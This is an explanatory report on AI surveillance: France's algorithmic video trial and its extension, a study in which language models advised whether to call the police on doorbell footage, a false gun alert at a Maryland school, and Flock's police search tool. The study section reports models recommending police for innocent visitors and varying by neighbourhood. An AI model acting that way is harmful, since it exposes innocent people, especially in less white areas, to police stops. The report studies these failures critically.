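The committee and the associations disagree more about which question matters than about the facts. The committee asked whether the operators had followed the rules and found that they mostly had, while the associations worried about how the rules would change. Some of the users' requests support that worry. RATP staff asked for permanent authorisations, the detection of fights and a way to follow individuals, and one wanted to find unlicensed street sellers.

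The two sides are closer on the software's usefulness. Dumortier (2026), a legal adviser to France's national human-rights commission, pointed out that neither the committee nor the parliamentary reports on the Games credited the software with a significant role in security at the event.

### From a 2025 deadline to 2030

Two senators, Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025), reviewed the trial in *Rapport d'information* shortly before the first authorisation ended on 31 March 2025. According to the Sénat's summary, they judged the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and they saw several reasons to continue the trial. A report from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, similarly called the technology interesting but any assessment premature.

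Parliament first tried to extend the trial through an addition to a bill on transport security. On 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council rejected the addition because it had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill (decision 2025-878 DC). The Council ruled only on parliamentary procedure and did not decide whether a longer trial would be constitutional. La Quadrature du Net (2025) cited the ruling as a precedent when it challenged amendments to a different law.

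Parliament later renewed the trial until 2027, this time in connection with the 2030 Winter Olympics in France. Before that renewal expired, the government proposed another in a wide-ranging public-order bill known as "Ripost". The version the Sénat (2026) debated in May included an article to extend the trial and widen its scope. Parliament passed the law in July, and the Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August 2026 (decision 2026-915 DC), as reported in RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026).

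According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), article 50 of the RIPOST law extends the trial to 2030 and no longer ties it to events. Operators can also use the software around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. An authorisation can last three months instead of one, and the authorities can renew it for as long as the threat persists. The interior ministry has to draw up the list of places, which was still unknown in September 2026.

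| | 2023 law | Ripost law, according to La Quadrature du Net |
|---|---|---|
| End of the trial | 31 March 2025 | 2030 |
| Where | Events at particular risk, and the transport serving them | Also buildings and public places at particular risk |
| Longest single authorisation | One month | Three months, renewable while the threat persists |

Longer authorisations would deal with one of the operators' main complaints, that they had too little time to calibrate the cameras. They would also make it possible to measure missed events properly. But the restriction to particular events was one of the safeguards the Constitutional Council relied on in 2023, and La Quadrature du Net expects the software to become almost permanent in some places. The group's 2024 prediction about the length and scope of the trial has so far proved right, but its prediction about face recognition has not come true within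 the trial.

Parliament did not extend the permission to shops. The deputy Paul Midy proposed an amendment to legalise software that analyses customers' movements in supermarkets, such as the French company Veesion's, but a joint committee of the two houses removed it. France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, had already found that Veesion's software for detecting suspicious gestures did not comply with data-protection law. In June 2024, a judge at the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, rejected the company's challenge. La Quadrature du Net reports that shops still use such software on a large scale.

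## Language models asked whether to call the police, and the evidence on bias

In the French trial, staff decided what to do about each alert. A home-camera company could instead have a language model look at a clip and advise the owner whether to call the police. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, gave three models this task, using 928 recordings from Ring cameras. Amazon had by then said it was exploring generative AI for new Ring products, so such a use was plausible.

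The models often recommended calling the police when nobody had committed a crime. Two of them were less likely to do so in neighbourhoods with more white residents, after the researchers allowed for other differences between the clips.

### 928 clips and two questions

The clips came from Neighbors, Ring's app for sharing recordings with people nearby. An earlier research team had collected 519,027 videos that users posted there between 2016 and 2020. Jain and colleagues chose clips from 2019 that lasted less than a minute, showed one person and came from the Los Angeles, San Francisco or New York area. They knew each camera's location to the nearest street intersection, which let them look up census figures on the race, age, income and housing of the people living nearby.

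Paid annotators recorded what the person in each clip did, whether it was day or night, and the person's gender and skin tone. Two annotators labelled each clip, and a third settled disagreements, which arose in 40% of cases. The annotators labelled 39% of the clips as thefts or break-ins. The others showed someone waiting at the door, leaving straight away or talking to a resident.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They received up to 10 still frames from each clip, at least a second apart and reduced to 512 by 512 pixels, with either the question "Is there a crime happening?" or "Should the police be called?" The prompt asked for a yes or no answer and a reason. It also described the person as "unfamiliar", although nothing in the frames shows whether the owner recognises a visitor, and this may have made the models more likely to answer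 yes.

The researchers put each question to each model three times per clip, which gave 2,784 responses per question.

| Model and question | Yes | No | Ambiguous | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, crime | 10 | 1,992 | 0 | 782 |
| GPT-4, police | 109 | 429 | 0 | 2,246 |
| Gemini, crime | 0 | 266 | 2,518 | 0 |
| Gemini, police | 1,284 | 1,131 | 369 | 0 |
| Claude, crime | 337 | 1,605 | 842 | 0 |
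| Claude, police | 1,237 | 317 | 1,230 | 0 |

Gemini never answered that a crime was happening, but it recommended calling the police in 46% of its responses. Claude answered that a crime was happening in 12% of its responses and recommended calling the police in 44%.

GPT-4 refused to answer four times out of five. When it did answer, it recommended calling the police 20% of the time, which was 4% of all its responses. Jain and colleagues left the refusals out of the 20% figure because a company could probably get round them by rewording the prompt or asking again. That is reasonable, but the figure then describes only the clips that GPT-4 gave an answer for. It refused more often when the clip showed a crime (85% of responses) than when it didn't (78%).

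### "No crime", but call the police

A model can answer that there is no crime and still recommend calling the police without contradicting itself. For example, a stranger trying door handles at night may not have broken in yet. In one of the paper's examples, though, GPT-4 gave different accounts of the same clip depending on the question. It said there was no crime because the person was standing near the door and reading some papers, but it recommended calling the police because the person seemed to be going through someone else's mail. The annotators had labelled the clip as a visitor waiting for a resident to answer.

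The next table compares clips with and without an annotated crime. The last row, calculated from the paper's counts, is the precision of the recommendations, assuming the police should be called only about crimes.

| | GPT-4 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the police, no crime in the clip | 11.9% | 38.5% | 43.0% |
| Recommended the police, crime in the clip | 38.9% | 57.9% | 46.6% |
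| Share of recommendations that concerned a crime | 60% | 49% | 41% |

Because 39% of the clips showed a crime, someone who picked clips at random would have a precision of 39%. Claude's was 41%.

Even these figures overstate how useful the models would be on a home camera, because crime is much rarer on an ordinary doorstep than among posts on Neighbors. As in the example of the dog and the deer, a "yes" multiplies the odds of a crime by the rate of "yes" answers when there is a crime divided by the rate when there is none. This ratio is 3.3 for GPT-4, 1.5 for Gemini and 1.1 for Claude. If one clip in 1,000 on a home camera shows a crime, a "yes" from Gemini raises the chance to about 1.5 in 1,000. The ratios might be higher on everyday recordings, which look more innocent than the clips people choose to post, but they would have to be hundreds of times higher before the advice was worth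 following on its own.

The models also differed in what led them to recommend calling the police. These percentages, again calculated from the paper's counts, are the shares of responses that recommended it. GPT-4's percentages exclude refusals, so some are based on very few answers (only 23 for home break-ins).

| What the person did, according to annotators | Clips | GPT-4 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
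| Waited at the door | 304 | 9% | 27% | 46% |
| Came to the door and left at once | 177 | 18% | 65% | 35% |
| Talked to a resident | 82 | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| Stole something | 232 | 28% | 52% | 44% |
| Broke into a vehicle, or tried to | 62 | 56% | 82% | 42% |
| Broke into a home, or tried to | 71 | 78% | 57% | 59% |

GPT-4's order is roughly what one would hope for. Gemini recommended calling the police more often for people who came to the door and left than for thieves. Some of those people ran away, which looks suspicious, but a courier in a hurry also comes to the door and leaves. A few still frames give a model little evidence for telling a courier from a thief. Claude recommended calling the police slightly more often for people waiting at the door than for people stealing.

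Darkness had a larger effect than most of these activities. With other factors held constant, a clip recorded at night was 33 to 48 percentage points more likely to lead to a police recommendation, depending on the model.

Different products could give different advice about the same clip. GPT-4 and Claude gave different types of answer for 77% of clips, partly because Claude often hedged and GPT-4 never did. When the researchers repeated the question to the same model, it gave a different type of answer in fewer than 10% of cases.

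### Skin tone and neighbourhood

To look for bias, Jain and colleagues used linear regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the chance of a "yes" when the other factors stay the same:

chance of yes = baseline + effect of activity + effect of night + effect of skin tone + … + b × share of white residents

The full version also included the person's gender and the area's median age, income, home price and share of owner-occupied homes. The table gives the estimates in percentage points. "Unclear" marks estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

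| Change in one factor | GPT-4 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark skin instead of light | −1 (unclear) | −6 | +4 (unclear) |
| All residents white instead of none | −31 | −16 | −9 (unclear) |

Dark skin did not clearly raise the rate for any of the models. Gemini's rate was lower for dark-skinned people, partly because it was 9 percentage points more likely to give an ambiguous answer about them. The researchers suspect that skin tone had so little effect because the field had already paid it so much attention.

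The neighbourhood result surprised the researchers because the prompts did not mention the location. GPT-4 was an estimated 19 percentage points less likely to recommend calling the police for a clip from an area with 80% white residents than for one from an area with 20%, when the clips were alike in every other recorded factor. For Gemini, the estimated difference was 9 points. If the models were responding to the neighbourhood at all, they must have detected it from the footage, perhaps from the buildings, the street or the lighting.

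The wording of the answers gives this some support. GPT-4 wrote more about delivery workers and high-visibility vests in majority-white areas. In other areas, Gemini's most distinctive phrases included "casing the property" and "looking around nervously". But "house for burglary" was among its distinctive phrases in majority-white areas, so the evidence is mixed.

Another of the paper's results seems to contradict the regression, which found that Gemini recommended calling the police less often in whiter areas. Among clips that showed a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police in 64.7% of responses to clips from majority-white areas and 51.8% of responses to clips from other areas.

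Both can be true, because the areas may differ in the clips they supply. Suppose there are 100 crime clips from each area, and more of the clips from the whiter area are from the night, when the models recommend the police more. These numbers are made up:

| | Yes at night | Yes by day | Yes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whiter area | 56 of 80 (70%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 62 of 100 |
| Less white area | 24 of 30 (80%) | 28 of 70 (40%) | 52 of 100 |

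The model recommends calling the police less often in the whiter area, both by day and at night. Its overall rate is still 10 points higher there, but only because more of that area's clips were recorded at night, when the model recommends the police more often. Unlike a plain count, the regression finds a lower rate in the whiter area because it compares clips from the same time of day.

In the real data, the cause might be the time of day, the kind of crime or the share of owner-occupied homes, all of which affected Gemini's answers. The paper's tables don't show which of these differed between the areas.

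The regression also estimates a single neighbourhood effect for all clips, with or without a crime. When Jain and colleagues looked at the two kinds of clip separately, they found almost no gap among clips without a crime (38% in majority-white areas and 39% elsewhere), so the gap came from clips that showed one. But that analysis did not hold the time of day or anything else constant. Neither calculation establishes whether Gemini would treat the same crime at the same hour differently in two neighbourhoods.

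The two results suggest different harms. Residents of less white areas face more unnecessary police visits if a model recommends the police more readily there, and get less help if it recommends the police less readily when there is a crime. Claude's figures hint at a third possibility. In majority-white areas, it recommended the police somewhat more often when there was a crime than when there wasn't (47.9% against 41.9%), but elsewhere the rates were practically equal (45.4% and 45.1%), so its advice there did not indicate whether there was a crime. However, this difference between areas is small enough to be chance.

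### How far the experiment can be trusted

The clips are ones that Ring owners chose to post. Earlier research found that Neighbors users disproportionately depicted people of colour as suspicious. Innocent clips from different areas may therefore differ before any model processes them. The researchers also searched by hand for clips of dark-skinned people, because a random sample contained few, and these made up 15% of the final set.

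The recorded factors explained only 37% of the variation in GPT-4's answers, 25% in Gemini's and 10% in Claude's. Jain and colleagues call the remaining variation arbitrary. Some of it surely is, but the six activity types leave out most of what a picture contains, and some of the variation could come from omitted details such as a crowbar in someone's hand. GPT-4's results come from only 257 clips because it refused to answer about the rest.

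The experiment also has no human comparison, since nobody showed residents or police officers the same 10 frames and asked them whether to call the police. The researchers thought it unlikely that residents would call the police in about 40% of cases without a crime. That seems right for people in general, though the owners of these cameras had found the clips worrying enough to share with their neighbours.

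All three models are now obsolete, so their percentages can't be assumed to apply to current ones. The method is still useful, because a company planning to offer this kind of advice can put both questions to its own model, using clips from different neighbourhoods, and check whether the answers depend on the crime or the surroundings.

### People whom detectors miss

With Nest cameras, a language model describes only the clips that an older detector has selected. This selection can introduce bias if the detector misses some groups more than others.

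Most of the evidence on bias comes from research on self-driving cars. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors. The miss rate was on average 20.14% higher for children than for adults, and every detector did significantly worse on children. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already reached the same conclusion about children.

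Size is probably a large part of why detectors miss children more often than adults, since a child covers fewer pixels at the same distance. Li and colleagues examined this by comparing the sizes of the boxes around detected and undetected pedestrians. The same would apply to security cameras. Microsoft's live detector ignores very small objects, so a child walking away from the camera falls below its size limit sooner than an adult.

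The evidence on skin tone is less consistent. Li and colleagues found similar average miss rates for dark-skinned and light-skinned people, and for men and women. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a newer study of pedestrian detection, cites earlier work in which detectors missed people with darker skin more often.

The choice of pictures may explain some of the disagreement. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), an early test of this question, used only pedestrians who were close to the car and mostly unobstructed, because nobody could judge the skin tone of the others. This excluded the distant, half-hidden people whom detectors miss most. An average over all conditions can also hide a difference that appears only in poor light. Li and colleagues suspected that brightness affected fairness, so they tested it separately. For a camera that works all night, a result from dim scenes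 would be more useful than an overall average.

Posture can also affect detection. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* sorted people by the position of their legs and elbows, the direction they faced and which joints were hidden, then tested eight detection methods and found biases related to pose. Road users are mostly upright, but people in front of a security camera also sit, crouch and lie down. These postures can cause software to mislabel people as well as miss them, as when the French software reported homeless people as abandoned objects.

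None of these studies used security cameras, which point down from a wall instead of along a road. The results are a good reason to test home and station cameras on children and in the dark, but the studies didn't measure those cameras' error rates.

### Weapons that are not in the picture

A language model can also describe a person correctly but invent other details. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) tests whether race affects this, using a set of AI-generated pictures called PAIRS. Each group of pictures shows people of different race and gender in the same surroundings. If a model describes a Black man and a white man differently in otherwise matching scenes, the difference can't come from the neighbourhood or the time of day, as it might in Jain and colleagues' clips.

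Fraser and Kiritchenko tested four models with direct questions and open-ended requests, and found racial and gender biases in all four. Some of their pictures showed scenes related to crime. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, captions for Black men were more likely to mention violence and to include weapons that weren't there.

This is the reverse of the Nest error in which Gemini called a homeowner's shotgun a "garden tool", but the cause may be similar. If a model's training text mentions weapons more often in connection with Black men, the word "gun" starts with a higher probability, and an unclear object in the hand may be enough to make the model output it. Fraser and Kiritchenko did not claim to have found the source of the bias, but thought it could come from the language model, the image encoder or the way developers trained the two together. The four models differed in all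 three.

A caption that reports a nonexistent gun would do more harm coming from a security camera than in a laboratory, especially if it triggers an automated action or reaches monitoring staff. But the study used artificial pictures and models that are now at least two years old, and it gives no error rate for any current camera.

*LVLM-Compress-Bench* (2025) later reused the pictures to test compressed models, which developers shrink so that they need less memory and computing power. Compression is relevant to cameras because a model has to be small to run on the device or on a hub in the home. The questions covered occupation, social status and crime. For status, high-status answers scored 1 and low-status answers scored −1, and the researchers averaged the scores over three runs. If a model gave high-status answers for 70% of white people and 50% of Black people, for instance, and low-status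 answers for the rest, the averages would be 0.4 and 0. A company whose full model passes such a test should repeat it after compression, since its customers will use the smaller version.

Users can introduce bias as well, for example when police officers include race in a search.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, software in Baltimore County, Maryland, labelled a bag of Doritos in a teenager's hand as a gun, and armed police came.

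The software was Gun Detect, made by the Virginia company Omnilert. It searches pictures from existing security cameras for objects that look like firearms. The county's school district had introduced it in 2023 and extended it to all its schools by spring 2024. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, the three-year contract cost $2.6 million.

Taki Allen, 16, was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The account of Omnilert's own review comes from the complaint in a lawsuit that Allen and three other students filed in November 2026, as Matthews (2026) reported in Newsweek's *What is Omnilalert?*

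| Time | Who or what | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alert | Gun Detect | Labelled the object a gun, with a score of 90% |
| Before the alert | Omnilert's monitoring staff | Looked at the image and forwarded it |
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's system | Sent the alert to school and police staff |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police facilitator | Decided there was no gun and cancelled the alert |
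| 7:17 p.m. | The principal | Reported the alert to the school's police officer |
| After 7:17 p.m. | The school's police officer | Called the local precinct, because it was after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first patrol officer | Arrived at the school |

The software made the first mistake, and Omnilert's staff made the second. The county's reviewers corrected both within two minutes, and the matter should have ended there. Under the district's rules, only its safety department could validate an alert and call the police, and the principal received alerts only for information.

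The principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the video. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education later concluded that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the text about the cancellation. According to The Banner's account of the office's report, the principal noticed the cancellation only after trying to reach safety staff and talking to the police, who had cleared the grounds by then.

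By the time officers set out, they were responding to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". That description left out the software's uncertainty and the alert's cancellation, even though a member of the police department had helped cancel the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

The students allege that at least six police cars came and that officers drew their guns, ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. Allen told the television station WBAL that about eight cars came and that his first thought was "was I about to die?", according to ABC 17 News. The officers found no weapon.

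Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Each additional recipient raises the chance that someone will miss the cancellation and call for help. For illustration, if each of the 15 had an independent 2% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one mistaken call would be 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or 26%. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts.

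### What Omnilert and the inspector general concluded

Omnilert expressed regret but said the process had worked as intended, because the software had detected a possible threat and sent it to people to review. A company spokesperson quoted in Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* blamed the unusual lighting, the bag's colours and how Allen was holding it. After the students sued, Omnilert told the Baltimore Banner it was "truly sorry for the fear they and their families experienced", according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026).

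Omnilert's defence is fair for the county's review, which caught the error, but weaker for the company's own staff, whose job was to stop such images from reaching the county.

The inspector general reported in November 2025 that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the bag alone. His hand was near his hip or pocket and held something that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. Allen described the position as "two hands and one finger out". The gun detector in Cannes also reacted to ordinary arm and hand movements.

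Allen and the other three students are Black, and people had complained to the inspector general that the software targeted students of colour. The inspector general concluded in the report that the software "did not show any bias", because it analyses a moving object and not a person's race or gender.

Software can perform worse for one group of people even without any information about race. It may, for instance, have more trouble separating a dark object from a dark hand. Jain and colleagues did not tell their models where a clip came from, and two of the models still gave different answers by neighbourhood. One incident can't show whether the county's software is biased, but the county could find out by comparing false alerts across groups of students, since it has thousands of alerts.

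Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believed racial bias had played a part. He also wondered whether the principal would have called anyone if the boys had been white, which testing the software could not show.

The inspector general's figures on accuracy are more informative. Omnilert's staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, according to Matthews, and fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded to the county over two years required a call to the police. So of every 2,500 objects the software flagged, staff forwarded about 100, and fewer than one of those required a call to the police.

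The students' lawyers describe this as a false-positive rate above 99%. Matthews points out that it isn't the same as a false-positive rate, because some alerts were for replica weapons or other objects worth checking. French evaluators would have classed some of these alerts as operational false positives. Still, the 90% score for Allen's hand is hard to read as a 90% chance of a gun when so few alerts of any kind needed the police.

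Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a gun its system allegedly missed. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, at Antioch High School in Nashville, which used Omnilert's technology. An injured student alleges that the system was running but did not detect the handgun before the shooting, and that Omnilert had not properly disclosed how camera placement, lighting and distance limit it. A court has not ruled on these claims. If they are true, a lower alert threshold might have caught the gun. But it would also send schools more images like Allen's, and Omnilert's staff would have to reject even more than 96% of the images they review.

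### Changes after the alert

The district retrained its administrators and its police partners in November 2025. It said it had also trained them before the system went live, but the inspector general could not confirm this because nobody supplied attendance records. The inspector general recommended holding training twice a year and having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone would see an alert in the same form. The district agreed to adopt the recommendations.

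In the same month, police searched another school in the county, Parkville High School, after another Omnilert alert, according to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI. The district and the police continued to support the system. They told a county councilman about cases in which it had helped prevent bad outcomes, but their joint statement described no such cases.

The ACLU blamed the Kenwood incident more on the people and institutions that had built a system around the software than on the software itself. The students are suing Omnilert for negligence, and the county, its school board and individual officials for how they handled the alert.

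The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, recommends on its web page *Omnilert* that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system and that dispatchers check whether an alert is still active before sending anyone. Either step would probably have stopped the response at Kenwood, even with the same mistaken label. The organisation also argues that an AI alert alone should never justify a stop or a search, which is close to the rule French law set for the Olympic trial.

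The students want the court to bar the county from using Gun Detect or any similar system until the county has better procedures for checking alerts and passing on cancellations. According to their complaint, Gun Detect is still running at Kenwood.

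## Flock FreeForm: police searches for people by description

FreeForm, a search tool from the Atlanta company Flock Safety, lets police search for people by description. An officer types something like "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat", and the software returns pictures of people who seem to fit. Police start these searches themselves, whereas at Kenwood High School they received an alert after software flagged an object.

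Flock is best known for roadside cameras that read licence plates. Thousands of law-enforcement agencies in 49 states can search its data and share it across jurisdictions, according to the Associated Press report *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026). FreeForm lets some of those agencies search for people too.

### What an officer can search

Flock Safety's product page, *Flock FreeForm*, describes a single search box for vehicles and people. Vehicle descriptions, such as "dark SUV with rear bumper damage", work on both plate readers and video cameras, but descriptions of people work only on video. Most of Flock's more than 120,000 cameras are plate readers, so far fewer can be used to find a person. The matching probably works much as it does in Ring's text search, though Flock doesn't describe its model.

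If the owners allow it, officers can also search video from other police agencies, campuses, businesses and neighbouring properties. They can set an alert for new recordings that seem to match a description, which turns the description into a watch list for anyone who fits it.

On its page, Flock quotes an operator at the Elk Grove police department who sometimes had to look through 6,000 results to find one car. With FreeForm, the operator said, "3 cars pop up". This is a supplier's success story about cars rather than people, and it doesn't show how often the right car was among the three. FreeForm may still save time, which would matter most in an urgent search, such as for a lost child in a yellow raincoat.

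Flock says the people search doesn't use face recognition. It also lists moderation of search terms, access permissions and audit logs (records of who searched, when and why) as safeguards. According to Thomas (2026), in a company blog post titled *Understanding Flock’s Testing and Development Program*, searches for slurs, sexual innuendo or people's names return no results. Thomas adds that if a search might touch on free speech, religion or assembly, the system warns the officer that going ahead will send the search to a superior for review.

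The software also displays a warning to officers that it may be wrong, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*. The article summarises work by WIRED reporters, who reconstructed part of the interface from code Flock sends to officers' browsers.

### How clothes can identify someone

A description singles someone out when few other people fit it. One search in police data, quoted in Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise*, was for a white woman with blonde hair, a grey shirt, black shorts, and blue and white shoes. Each detail rules out most of the people who fitted the details before it:

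share who fit = share with detail 1 × share of those with detail 2 × share of those with detail 3 × …

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 1 in 4 passers-by is a white woman, 1 in 5 of those is blonde, 1 in 10 of those wears a grey shirt, 1 in 10 of those wears black shorts, and 1 in 50 of those has blue and white shoes. Then 1 person in 100,000 fits the whole description. Another search in the same data was for a man in a black T-shirt and shorts, which might fit 1 person in 80.

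| Description | Expected to fit among 10,000 passers-by | Expected to fit among 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Man, black T-shirt, shorts | 125 | 25,000 |
| White woman, blonde, grey shirt, black shorts, blue and white shoes | 0.1 | 20 |

A match to the detailed description is weaker evidence when the search covers more people. In a small town where police know the woman was present, anyone who fits is very probably her. But if an officer runs the same search on cameras that recorded 2 million people, about 20 other women will fit, and the software will be correct to return them.

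The software also makes matching errors. If it wrongly matched 1 passer-by in 1,000, it would return 10 wrong people in the small town alongside the right one, a precision of about 9%. Adding details to the description helps only if the software can detect them. CLIP often failed on small details in surveillance images, and a distant person's shoe or tattoo takes up very few pixels. Flock's Condor video cameras can partly compensate by zooming in on people automatically.

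Clothing identifies someone only until they change. A search for a grey shirt will miss later footage of a person who has taken it off, and by the next day the description may match only other people. Tattoos last for years, but a sleeve can hide them.

Within those limits, police can use a description to find someone's name without comparing faces. Each match gives a place and time, and several in a row give a route. If the route ends at a front door, the officer has an address. If it ends at a car, the officer may be able to get the plate number from the same system's plate readers and the owner's name from vehicle records.

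A false match is usually harmless in a home-camera search, but in a police search it gives officers the whereabouts of the wrong person, whom they may then stop. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing two cities over automated licence-plate readers (ALPRs), lists one case of mistaken arrest in *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). Police in Auburn, Washington, used Flock cameras to track down a shooting suspect and arrested the wrong man. It is unclear from the entry whether the error came from the cameras or the officers.

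### Searches for people in the logs

In July 2026, 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reported that police departments had used Flock cameras to search for people at least hundreds of times. Searches included "heavy-set male with a black and white hat" and "person on skateboard", and some referred to race or signs of political affiliation. Searches for people typically covered fewer cameras than searches for vehicles, but some covered many hundreds.

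Flock denies that anyone can search by race, ethnicity, religion or nationality, according to Jalopnik. The search for a white woman shows that an officer typed a race, but not what the software returned. Thomas's list of blocked terms includes racial slurs but not ordinary words for race.

Witnesses often mention race, so an officer who includes it in a search may just be repeating a victim's description. But the software then has to sort everyone who walked past by apparent race. If the description is vague, such as a race and a black T-shirt, nearly everyone the search returns will be innocent and of that race, and any mistaken stops will affect that group.

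The number of police searches may be a little lower than it looks. In *The Platform*, van Pelt went through records from Dunwoody, a suburb of Atlanta, and found that a Flock vice-president had run searches on the city's live system in October 2025. Two of them were "person on skateboard" and "person wearing orange vest and construction hat", which 404 Media gave as examples of police searches. Flock employees had accounts under the Dunwoody police department, so other departments' logs attributed their searches to Dunwoody police. This can't explain the whole finding, but it shows that a log entry under a police department's name doesn't prove that an officer made the search.

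Van Pelt, a fierce critic of Flock, runs Have I Been Flocked?, a website that collects audit logs released under public-records laws. According to the site, its collection is incomplete and often redacted, so any count from it is a minimum for the searches recorded and can't show what share of all Flock searches are for people.

### Flock's own searches in Dunwoody

*Who Is Flock Intelligence?*, published by Have I Been Flocked?, reports that the Dunwoody logs also contain 606 searches by an organisation called "Flock Intelligence" between August and December 2025. More than 80% of these searches used FreeForm. The user's name, the search filters and the case number were hidden in the logs.

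The website considered explanations ranging from testing to employees selling information to criminals, but testing is far more likely. Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* reported in August 2025 that Flock was launching a product with that name, which searches police data using ordinary language. The searches also look like tests because they describe the same car or armoured truck month after month, with small variations.

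The logs record how Flock's moderation treated each description. The table also includes one search that Thomas reported and one from van Pelt, in *The Column Disappeared. So Did the Explanation*.

| What someone typed | What the moderation did |
|---|---|
| "vehicle with trump bumper sticker" | Warned, then allowed |
| "american flag" | Warned, then allowed |
| "vehicle with a Falcons logo" | Allowed |
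| "Star of David" | Blocked |
| "car with two occupants" | Blocked |
| "crazy looking car" | Blocked |
| "yellow backpack", as a search for a person | Allowed |
| "tweaker on a bike" | Allowed |

Blocking "car with two occupants" fits Flock's rule that plate readers can't be used to search for people. Allowing searches for political stickers also fits the published rule, which provides for a warning and a review but not a refusal. An officer can therefore search for cars with a particular candidate's sticker, and the main protection is that a superior is supposed to review the search afterwards. The handling of insults is harder to defend. The moderation blocked a search for a crazy-looking car but allowed "tweaker", slang for someone who uses methamphetamine. A camera can't show whether someone uses the drug, so the software can only return people whose appearance it associates with the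 word.

Thomas replied that Dunwoody had explicitly agreed to be a testing partner and that Flock has to try forbidden searches to make sure the software blocks them. This is a reasonable way to test a filter, but it is less consistent with another statement van Pelt quotes from Flock's website, that "Nobody from Flock Safety is accessing or monitoring your footage." One demonstration had used a camera at a Jewish community centre. Flock denied accusations of spying on children, but said it would train employees to hold demonstrations only in more public places, such as retail car parks.

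### "Loitering" and the number 1,200

In September 2026, *Cops Are Using Flock to Spy on People* (Biddle, 2026) reported in The Intercept that police had searched Flock cameras more than 1,200 times while investigating loitering and similar offences. The next day, *Flock Camera Logs Show Police Tracking People for Hanging Around* (Corvin, 2026) said that police had used 1,200 cameras and "loitering labels". The second article is wrong on both details, which changes what the records are evidence of. The 1,200 figure refers to searches, and loitering was one of the offences police were investigating.

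Here the officer chose "Curfew/Loitering/Vagrancy Violations" from Flock's list of offences as the reason for the search, whereas some camera software applies "loitering" as an event label itself. The records therefore show that police thought loitering was worth a search, but they don't show whether software can recognise it.

The 1,200 searches come from the logs of one small town, Plano, Illinois. Police elsewhere ran many of them, and Plano's cameras were only a small part of what those searches covered. On 31 January, police in Norcross, Georgia, used a smartphone to search 6,098 camera networks, each with an unknown number of cameras. That search could have left an entry in thousands of towns' logs, so adding up different towns' totals would count the same searches many times. Plano's log alone, however, misses every search that didn't include its cameras.

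Many searches were for licence plates, and others were for people on foot. Police gave no case number for most of them. Police in LaGrange, Georgia, searched more than 15,000 networks because someone had been "lingering at a stop sign around midnight". Flock did not respond to Biddle's request for comment.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found similarly minor reasons in millions of plate searches. At Buford City Schools in Georgia, EFF reported, school police ran more than 375 searches in 15 months, over half of their total, to check whether pupils lived in the district. When a search takes only a few seconds, little stops officers from searching for trivial reasons.

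### Who reads the audit log

Some officers have searched for private reasons. The Institute for Justice's list had reached 197 incidents by September 2026, including stalking, other personal searches and a few errors. Prosecutors in Lufkin, Texas, charged an officer who had allegedly searched more than 10,000 times for an ex-girlfriend and people she knew. In Georgia, a police chief tracked an ex-girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times. The listed cases concern plate readers, but the people with access to FreeForm work in similar departments under similar supervision.

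Audit logs are meant to catch this, and sometimes they do. The police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees in August 2026 after Flock's audit function, which was then voluntary, revealed improper searches. In other places, outsiders found the evidence in the logs. Reporters found that a Florida deputy had searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. The Institute for Justice also found that a reporter in another Florida county had noticed in public logs that a sergeant had looked up a partner hundreds of times.

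Nobody notices partly because there are so many entries. Have I Been Flocked?'s *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* estimates that a town that shares its cameras nationally would have to review about 150,000 searches a week. At ten seconds each, that would take about 417 hours, or more than ten people working full time.

The reasons police enter for searches are often useless. In Norfolk, Virginia, "cj", "stolen" and "inv" accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years, and one officer repeatedly entered "la la la la". Between June 2024 and October 2025, police ran hundreds of license plate searches with terms for Roma people, often without mentioning a crime, and EFF found no sign that any agency had flagged the searches.

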